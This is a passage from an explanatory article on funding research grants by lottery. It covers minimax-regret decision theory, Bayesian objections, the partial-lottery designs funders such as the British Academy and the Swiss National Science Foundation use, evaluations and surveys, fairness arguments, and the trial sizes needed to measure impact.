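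*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of this field, credits Manski with distinguishing "uncertainty", where a large enough sample would reveal the best policy, from "ambiguity", where no sample would. Suppose a grant scheme raised research output by 2 points in a neighbouring country, and a funder believes that the effect at home is within 3 points of that. The home effect then lies between −1 and 5, however precisely the neighbours measured theirs. Under minimax regret, the funder would adopt the scheme with a probability of 5/6, or give it to five-sixths of its applicants.

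Jörg Stoye worked out the minimax-regret rule for noisy data of this kind in 2012. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that in a broad class of such problems, maximin keeps the existing policy no matter what the data show. Minimax regret uses the data, but when the remaining range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules satisfy it equally well. All of these rules draw lots for at least some results, and they can recommend quite different things from the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the rule that draws lots least often. In their main example, it does so only if the estimated range for the effect includes both gains and losses.

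How much a funder should randomise depends on how it measures regret, not only on whether the probabilities are ambiguous. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) replaces average regret with average squared regret, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The best rule then always splits people between the two treatments, even when the range is narrow.

### If the worst case comes after the draw

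The guarantees so far assume that which proposals are best doesn't depend on which ones win. Goldberg and colleagues describe MERIT as a game against an opponent who sees the funder's probabilities and picks the worst possible ranking before the draw. An opponent who chose after the draw would always make the losers the best proposals, so a coin toss between two proposals would never pick the better one.

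*Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) describes the difference as one between the worst case of the average and the average of the worst cases. When M is 4, the draw that funds B three times in four has a largest average regret of 0.75. If the worst happens after each draw, the funder loses 1 when the draw picks B and 3 when it picks A, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Funding B outright would lose at most 1. In *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014) prove that randomising never raises the largest regret if the opponent knows the probabilities but not the result, so whether a draw can do harm depends on whether the worst case is set before or after it.

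In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg argued that people prefer bets with known odds to bets on an urn whose mix of two colours nobody knows. Howard Raiffa replied that flipping a coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the mix. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes the long debate that followed over whether an imagined flip removes the ambiguity. According to *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), the hedge works only if the person commits to the coin's result. Once the coin has landed, the person holds a bet on one colour, and the urn's mix is still unknown.

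Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that a draw made before the outcome is determined leaves the chooser with an ambiguous bet whatever the result of the draw, and can even be worse than no draw because the chooser then has two unknowns to worry about. Only a draw made afterwards evens out the payoffs. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a case in which part of the outcome is determined before the choice and part after it, so randomising removes only some of the ambiguity.

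A grant funder can reasonably reply that much of what determines a proposal's value is already fixed by the day of the draw, such as whether a molecule binds to its target. Later events, such as a key researcher leaving, rarely depend on the draw. One exception is a winner who stops trying once the money arrives, and a draw doesn't protect against that.

The reply is stronger when the choice is repeated. If a funder tosses a fair coin for each of 100 pairs of proposals, it has a 99.8 percent chance of picking the better one at least 36 times, whatever the proposals are like, because the odds depend only on the coin. A fixed rule, such as taking the applicant from the better-known university, might be wrong in all 100 pairs. For a single grant, the guarantee describes only the procedure, so a funder who judges its position after the draw has gained nothing from it.

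### Splitting the money instead

If the funder can divide the grant, it can hedge without a lottery. With an M of 4, it could give B three-quarters of the money and A one-quarter. If payoffs are proportional to money, the total is 0.25 if B fails and 3.25 if B succeeds, which is 0.75 below the best possible result in each case. The draw has the same regret on average, but the split's shortfall is certain, and an opponent who moves last has no draw to react to. Diminishing returns would favour the split further.

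Manski illustrates the difference with an imaginary fatal disease that has two possible treatments, only one of which works. Patients cannot take both. Giving each treatment to half of the population saves half of it. Choosing one treatment for everyone by a coin toss gives each person the same chance of survival, but the whole population lives or dies together. Montiel Olea and colleagues measure welfare as an average, so, as they point out, the same mathematics covers both policies. The policies still differ greatly for anyone who wants to avoid total loss.

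Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) lists two exceptions to splitting: large fixed costs and ethical objections to treating similar people differently. When projects can't be partly funded, choosing between them by lottery still gives each one a share of the budget on average.

A funder with many such projects can get the same protection by spreading its grants in a fixed pattern only if the projects share one unknown. Suppose there are 100 pairs like A and B, with an M of 4, and the funder backs the long shot in 75 pairs that it names in advance. If a single fact decides all the long shots, such as whether a new technique works, the regret is 75 either way. If each long shot has its own unknown, the worst case is that the 75 funded ones fail and the other 25 would have succeeded, and the regret is 75 × 1 + 25 × 3, or 150. Backing the long shot in every pair would cap the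 regret at 100. Choosing the 75 pairs at random brings the average regret back to 75 for any pattern of successes and failures, which no fixed choice of whole grants can do.

Randomising can also help under criteria other than regret. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, for any risk measure that penalises ambiguity there is some decision problem in which a random choice strictly beats every fixed one. The paper also finds that when the probabilities are known, randomising gives no advantage if the chooser can blend the options freely and the risk measure rewards blending.

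### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian assigns every unknown a probability, even if it is only a considered guess. If B succeeds with probability p, its expected impact is p × M, and the funder should back it whenever p is above 1/M, which is 25 percent for an M of 4 and 1 percent for an M of 100. The minimax-regret lottery is the best choice only for someone who believes that p is exactly 1/M, and then any other lottery is just as good. On this view, using the criterion implies a strange, unstated assumption that the chance of success falls as the promised prize grows. If p is really 0.1 percent and M is 100, a funder using the criterion backs B 99 times in 100 and gets an average impact of 0.11, whereas A would yield 1.

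A probability that nobody can defend doesn't become reliable just because the Bayesian approach requires one. Goldberg and colleagues note that models of reviewer error have often done badly in practice, and that funders can't check the models because they seldom learn the true quality of proposals. Manski considers the Bayesian approach reasonable for a planner who finds some set of probabilities credible. Otherwise, he thinks, the planner can call a decision reasonable but not optimal.

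A Bayesian funder, though, only has to judge whether p is above or below 1/M, and for a very large M a rough guess may be enough. Partial knowledge also helps the minimax-regret funder. Suppose M is 100 and the funder is sure that p lies between 0.5 and 5 percent. B's expected impact is then between 0.5 and 5, and B's chance of being funded under the formula is (5 − 1)/(5 − 0.5), or 89 percent. A Bayesian who settles on the middle of the range for p, 2.75 percent, would fund B for certain. By the Bayesian's estimate, the lottery's expected impact is about 0.19 lower than the 2.75 from funding B.

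## Lotteries in use and what has been measured

Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, sorted the schemes they could document by how much each left to chance. In every scheme, a panel screened the proposals, and every proposal in the draw had the same chance of funding. Weighted rules such as the softmax lottery, which give better proposals better odds, therefore had no track record among these schemes.

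### Four designs

The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery to choose among all proposals that pass a quality threshold. It began doing this in 2013, with grants of NZ$150,000 for early and potentially transformative ideas. Applicants submit anonymous six-page proposals. Reviewers judge whether the research could be transformative and whether it is exploratory but viable. A proposal qualifies if most reviewers answer yes to both questions. The council gives each qualifying proposal a random number and funds them in that order until the money runs out. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a similar design since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000.

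The Swiss National Science Foundation holds lotteries only among proposals whose uncertainty intervals contain the funding line. Its reviewers grade proposals from A to D, and so many landed near B that reviewers were adding pluses and minuses to separate them. The panel can also reject the whole group instead of holding a lottery, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026).

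In a third design, the funder automatically awards grants to the best proposals and draws lots among the other good ones. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide for funders, describes this as funding the "musts" and drawing among the "shoulds". The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used this design in a small-grant scheme for risky ideas. Reviewers removed the weak proposals and picked the few they agreed were best, and a lottery decided among the rest.

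In the fourth design, the draw comes before any review. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education uses it in Freiraum, a programme for new ideas in university teaching. Applicants send an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation draws 500 of these, and the winners have seven weeks to write a proposal of up to 9,000 characters. Two academics and a student review each proposal, and a committee chooses among them.

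The impact a design gives up depends on how widely expected impacts differ. Suppose a large pool competes for grants, one applicant in four can win, and reviewers' scores equal expected impact. If expected impacts follow a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, the top fraction f of applicants contributes 3 × f^(1/3) per applicant in the pool. Suppose also that the funder gives automatic awards to the top 12.5 percent and draws the other half of its grants from the next 25 percent. The automatic awards contribute 1.5. Funding the entire top 37.5 percent would contribute 2.16, and the draw adds half of the difference on average. The total is 1.83 per applicant in the pool, or 7.33 per grant.

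| Design | Average per grant, Pareto expected impact | Average per grant, quality within 7 percent, then Pareto luck |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k ranking | 7.56 | 3.18 |
| Fund the top 24%, draw the last grants from the next 2% | 7.56 | 3.18 |
| Fund the top 12.5%, draw the rest from the next 25% | 7.33 | 3.18 |
| Draw among the top 37.5% | 5.77 | 3.17 |
| Draw half of the applicants, then rank those | 4.76 | 3.16 |

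The third and fourth rows keep the same 37.5 percent of applicants in contention, but a draw among all of them loses 24 percent of the ranking's impact, while the version with automatic awards loses 3 percent. When a funder can foresee who the exceptional candidates are, exempting them from the draw preserves nearly all of the impact. In the last column, where most of the skew comes from luck, every design loses less than 1 percent. The figures leave out what applicants and reviewers spend, and reducing that spending is the main argument for a draw before review.

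### Who uses them

| Design | Funders |
|---|---|
| Draw around the funding line | Research Council of Norway; Science Foundation Ireland; the UK's Natural Environment Research Council; Swiss National Science Foundation |
| Automatic awards, then a draw | Volkswagen Foundation (ended); Austrian Science Fund; Novo Nordisk Foundation (Denmark) |
| Draw above a threshold | Health Research Council and Science for Technological Innovation (New Zealand); New Frontiers in Research Fund (Canada); British Academy |
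| Draw before review | Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education (Germany); Villum Foundation (Denmark) |

The first three rows follow Feliciani and colleagues' classification. Villum is a recent addition. According to *'Lottery First' methods*, the Research on Research Institute's notice for a funders' meeting on 16 December 2026, rising demand had pushed success rates down, and in its past two calls Villum used a lottery among expressions of interest to fix the number of full applications.

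*基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), another summary of the *Nature* feature, reports that the Research on Research Institute has recorded more than ten funders that use or have tested partial lotteries, with 11 new cases since 2022. Single awards range from a few thousand dollars to over $1 million. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) also counts the Wellcome Trust, the innovation charity Nesta, the University of Leeds and several learned societies. A small sleep-research programme in Canada is trying to adopt a draw, according to *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (The Transmitter, 2026).

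Lotteries still decide a small part of research money, though nobody has added up the total. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced its scheme, the grants with a draw made up roughly 10 percent of its research project funding, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*, and the draw picks only some of the winners. Gigerenzer and colleagues name five large agencies that had explored partial lotteries without adopting them: the US National Science Foundation, the European Research Council, the French and German national agencies, and UKRI. Including UKRI is debatable, because the Natural Environment Research Council, which is part of it, has used a partial lottery.

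### A draw before review in Germany

*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) compares three rounds of Freiraum. In 2022 the foundation accepted about 600 proposals on a first-come, first-served basis and reviewed those. In 2023 and 2024 it held a draw for the right to apply. In 2024, 5,792 eligible people entered the draw, 500 won, 461 submitted a full proposal and 152 received funding. Those funded were 2.6 percent of entrants and about a third of those who wrote a full proposal.

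| | 2022, first come, first served | 2023, draw | 2024, draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women among award holders | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Number of awards | 234 | 174 | 152 |

A blind draw can't favour women, so any lasting change has to come from who enters or from what reviewers do afterwards. The evidence for a change in awards is weak. Luebber and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the usual two-sided 95 percent interval for the rise includes zero in each year alone. By a rough calculation, the interval for the two years pooled just excludes zero. The lottery was also compared with an unusual scheme, first come, first served, which rewards people who can drop everything to write a proposal before the portal closes, so the result may be better evidence about that rule than about ordinary peer review.

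Running the 2024 round took an estimated €4.19 million of people's time, 8.4 percent of the €50 million budget. Luebber and colleagues estimate that ordinary review would have taken €13.13 million, and so put the saving at 68 percent. The €13.13 million rests on asking entrants how likely they would have been to submit a full proposal without a draw. They may have overstated this, since their answers committed them to no work.

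Even with the draw, most of the writing time went into expressions of interest. Survey respondents and their collaborators spent 10.7 hours on each expression of interest and 72 hours on each full proposal, which implies about 65,000 hours for the 6,033 expressions submitted and 33,000 for the 461 proposals. The estimate for full proposals is shaky because only 82 applicants answered that survey.

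The study can't show whether the draw lowered the quality of what the foundation funded. Reviewers rated the proposals 45.9 on a scale from 0 (worse than expected) to 100 (better than expected), but Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the full texts. The loss could be large. If expected impacts followed the Pareto law above and reviewers could see them perfectly, the best 152 of 5,792 entrants would have an average expected impact of 34, against 6.6 for the best 152 of a random 500. Real reviewers would capture far less of that difference, and the impact of teaching projects may vary much less.

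### The British Academy and Austria

Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from 643 in 2022 to 1,257 in 2025–26, according to 冯. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and won 11 percent of awards before the trial. The shares are now 19 and 17 percent. Both rose by about six percentage points, so the draw seems to have changed who applies much more than how well each group does. The Academy's head of research awards told *Nature* that many scholars used not to apply because they assumed people at the leading universities would get all the money, but acknowledged that several factors may explain the change.

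Encouraging more people to apply also increases the total work of writing proposals. The Academy made 244 awards in the 2025–26 round, a success rate of 19 percent. The same number of awards from 643 applications would have been a success rate of 38 percent. If the number of awards has stayed about the same, applicants as a group now write twice as many proposals for each award.

The Academy used to give unsuccessful applicants no feedback. It can now tell them whether they missed the threshold or lost the draw, and some who lost the draw mention that they passed the threshold when they apply elsewhere. Its chief executive has reported that rejected applicants are more accepting of the outcome, in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). These reports compare the years before and after the change, with no control group. The trial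 now runs to 2028, and the Academy has promised a full analysis only after it ends, in *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*.

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme is the only one covered here whose research results have been evaluated. Since 2019 it has awarded grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous applications, an international jury selects the fundable ones, and a draw helps decide the final awards. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that compared the programme's applicants and projects with those of the fund's ordinary grants. Past citations mattered less for winning a 1000 Ideas grant than an ordinary one, while signs of novelty and of work across disciplines mattered more. Citations to the funded projects also varied significantly more than citations to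 projects with ordinary grants. About a quarter of award holders said their project had failed to meet its original aims, though most had no trouble publishing.

Vingre credits the draw with changing what gets funded. But the programme also asks for risky ideas, hides applicants' names and gives smaller grants, and a comparison with ordinary grants can't separate the effects of these features from the effect of the draw. Hiding names would by itself weaken the link with past citations. Small grants probably lead to fewer papers each, which makes average citations per project vary more, whatever the quality. A wider spread helps a funder who wants total impact only if the average doesn't fall.

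### What applicants think

The New Zealand council's applicants were the first to be surveyed about lotteries. Of 126 respondents, 63 percent accepted a draw for the council's exploratory grants and 25 percent opposed it, but only 40 percent favoured one for other types of grant. Support was highest among people who had won. Respondents also wanted outstanding applications to be funded without a draw, which the council's design doesn't allow.

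Luebber and colleagues asked Freiraum's entrants to choose between two schemes with the same overall odds. In one, a draw selects one in ten entrants, who then go through review with a 40 percent success rate. In the other, everyone writes a full proposal and 4 percent succeed. The entrants split almost evenly, with 49.6 percent choosing the draw and 47.8 percent ordinary review. While 84 percent preferred the draw on workload, only 35 percent preferred it on fairness and 25 percent on the quality of what gets funded. Many people would therefore accept a process they consider less fair to avoid writing proposals that will probably fail.

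Both surveys covered people who had applied to a scheme they knew used a lottery, so they left out researchers who dislike lotteries enough not to apply. Only 16 percent of Freiraum's entrants responded.

### Simulated comparisons

Feliciani and colleagues also simulated the designs, with 100 proposals in each run. A proposal's reference score is what the panel would give it with unlimited time and knowledge. The panel's actual score adds random error and a bias towards an irrelevant trait, such as the applicant's gender. Five reviewers, each using a five-grade scale, then produce a ranking with ties.

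They judged each design on how closely its awards track the reference scores (correctness), how little they track the irrelevant trait (freedom from bias), and how evenly money spreads when the same proposals go through the process repeatedly. In general, designs that relied more on chance were less correct but also less biased, and they spread money more evenly. A draw that only breaks ties hardly differed from ordinary peer review in correctness or bias. This is unsurprising because, by a rough calculation, only about a dozen of the 100 proposals in their main setting would share the grade at the funding line, and those are nearly equal.

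Results varied most among designs with automatic awards. With 10 percent of the grants awarded by draw, the results resembled those of peer review, and with 90 percent they resembled those of a draw among all fundable proposals. Feliciani and colleagues found no published discussion of how funders choose this share, though the share matters more than whether a scheme counts as a lottery.

Some results changed under stronger competition, with a quarter of proposals funded instead of half and a higher quality bar. Tie-breaking by lottery then spread money more evenly than a design in which the lottery decided 10 percent of the grants, because so many strong proposals tied at the funding line. Screening also mattered more, as a lottery among fundable proposals was clearly more correct than one among all proposals, but also more biased.

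These simulations can't measure how much impact is lost by using a lottery. The reference score is the panel's own ideal judgement, which may be wrong, and its maximum of 1 rules out heavy tails.

### Fairness and repeated exclusion

Jain and colleagues take their fairness argument for lotteries from John Broome, who bases it on people's claims to a good. Suppose two patients have nearly equal claims to one kidney, with survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 if they receive it. Always giving it to the first treats the second as if they had no claim at all. Broome calls a chance of receiving the kidney a "surrogate satisfaction" for the person who doesn't get it.

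The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If two patients had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 of winning, the second would occasionally win, and the first would die because of the draw. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery that gives the good outright to those with the strongest claims, excludes those with the weakest and draws among those near the cutoff. It is a version of the design with automatic awards in which the odds favour stronger claims.

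Research grants fit the theory less well than kidneys do. A public grant is mainly meant to benefit the people who will use the results, whereas a kidney is meant to benefit the patient who receives it, so an applicant with a good idea may have no claim of their own to the money. People who think merit creates a claim, as Jain and colleagues do, will disagree.

Their argument about repeated exclusion doesn't depend on settling this. Suppose three employers each interview 50 of the same 200 candidates. If they use the same scores, the same 50 people get every interview and 150 get none. If each employer instead interviews the top 25 and fills the other 25 places by its own lottery among the next 50, each person in that middle group has a 1/8 chance of getting no interview, and the number of people with none falls to about 131 on average. Shared scores are plausible, since more than 60 percent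 of the hundred largest American companies use the same vendor of hiring software, according to a report Jain and colleagues cite.

In one set of simulations, each employer saw candidates' scores with a little error and accepted a quarter of the candidates, and the size of the lottery varied. With more than two employers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2 percent reduced the share of candidates whom every employer rejected by more than 20 percent.

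Lotteries also reduced accuracy only slightly on real data. Jain and colleagues used models on Swiss unemployment records to pick the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for a year, who would get help finding a job. The models were right for 63.3 percent of those selected. Filling half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered that share by 0.8 percent. A more careful method is to train 11 versions of a model on different halves of the data, give a place to anyone all 11 select, and set the other candidates' odds by how many versions selected them. For one type of model, this lowered the share by 0.2 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for an equally large lottery around the cutoff.

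Utility here is either yes or no for each person, so nobody can count as much as a hundred others. When impact is heavy-tailed, the loss from this kind of lottery is still modest if the scores are right, about 3 percent in the Pareto example above, but only because the top candidates are selected without a draw. A weighted lottery over everyone, which Broome's theory requires in its pure form, would lose far more.

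### Objections about merit and trust

According to 虎嗅网, philosophers of science object that a project's value depends on the methods it builds on and the questions it answers, which experts can take into account but a draw can't. This objection has limited force against a partial lottery, because experts have already judged the proposals that enter the draw. It applies fully to a draw held before review.

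Barnett, who argues for lotteries and is helping to assess the British Academy's trial, lists other objections, including that a draw may reward the less deserving, attract weaker applicants and lead people to put in less effort. Gigerenzer and colleagues report some evidence against the last objection from pilot studies, in which applicants spent as much time on proposals for partial lotteries as on others. But this finding also counts against one of supporters' main arguments, that lotteries save applicants time.

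Barnett cites Katalin Karikó, a pioneer of messenger RNA medicine, as an example of how poorly panels can judge. She was once the only one of seven applicants for six places to be rejected. A draw would have given her an 86 percent chance of a place. But the example was chosen with hindsight, and a draw would also have put each of the other six applicants at risk of rejection.

Critics also worry about politics, because handing out taxpayers' money by luck is hard to explain. Gigerenzer and colleagues accept that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust in research funding. The surveys above can't test this because they asked applicants, not taxpayers. The risk is hardest to justify for tie-breaking draws. Feliciani and colleagues argue that if such a draw is about as fair as peer review, a funder would need another reason to adopt something so controversial, such as lower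 costs.

Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, criticizes partial lotteries as "decaf lotteries" that keep too much peer review. Researchers still write proposals and reviewers still read them, so little time is saved, and reviewers can still reject unusual ideas during screening. Roumbanis cites a study of the European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers that found a penalty for risky proposals and traced it partly to the hurried first round of screening. Roumbanis would give universities most of the money directly and distribute the rest by a draw with no review. In the Pareto example, that draw averages 3 per grant, against 7.56 for a correct ranking, so it is justified only if reviewers judge very poorly or proposals take a very large amount of work.

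### Why no trial has settled the question of impact

None of these evaluations assigned applicants or calls at random to a lottery or to ordinary review. Even a funder who did so would need an enormous trial. Suppose that 1 percent of awards under one rule lead to a result in the top 1 percent of its field, and that another rule raises the share to 1.5 percent. This would be a major improvement for a funder who cares about exceptional results. The number of awards needed under each rule is roughly

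(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 0.01 and 0.015 the answer is about 7,700 awards per rule, or 15,500 altogether. At the British Academy's 244 awards a round, that is 63 rounds. A doubling from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 awards per rule, and a rise from 1 to 1.1 percent about 163,000.

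Counting total citations instead of top results would not fix the trial if the tail index is below 2, because the variance is then infinite and a few awards determine which rule looks better.

Tie-breaking schemes are even harder to test. If a draw decides one award in ten and raises the share of top results among those awards from 1 to 1.5 percent, the programme's overall share rises only to 1.05 percent. Comparing whole programmes would require about 640,000 awards under each rule, so a trial would need to compare only the awards that the two rules decide differently.

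Barnett points out that every lottery is already a randomised trial of funding. Some countries have allocated medical school places by lottery, and researchers used such lotteries to show that having a doctor in the family improves relatives' health. Comparing winners with losers in the same way would show what a grant does for a researcher, but not whether a panel could have chosen better winners.

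A funder could find that out with the test Lindner and Nakamura described, in which reviewers rank the whole pool before a random draw. Suppose the draw funds half of the pool and 1 percent of its awards produce top results, while 1.5 percent would if the funder followed the ranking. The rate must then be 1.5 percent in the upper half of the ranking and 0.5 percent in the lower half. Because the draw funds proposals from both halves, the funder can compare the two rates, and telling them apart takes about 3,100 awards in all, a fifth of the number needed for a trial with two separate rules. The British Academy would still need 13 rounds, and its reviewers would have to do the fine ranking that the lottery was supposed to spare them.
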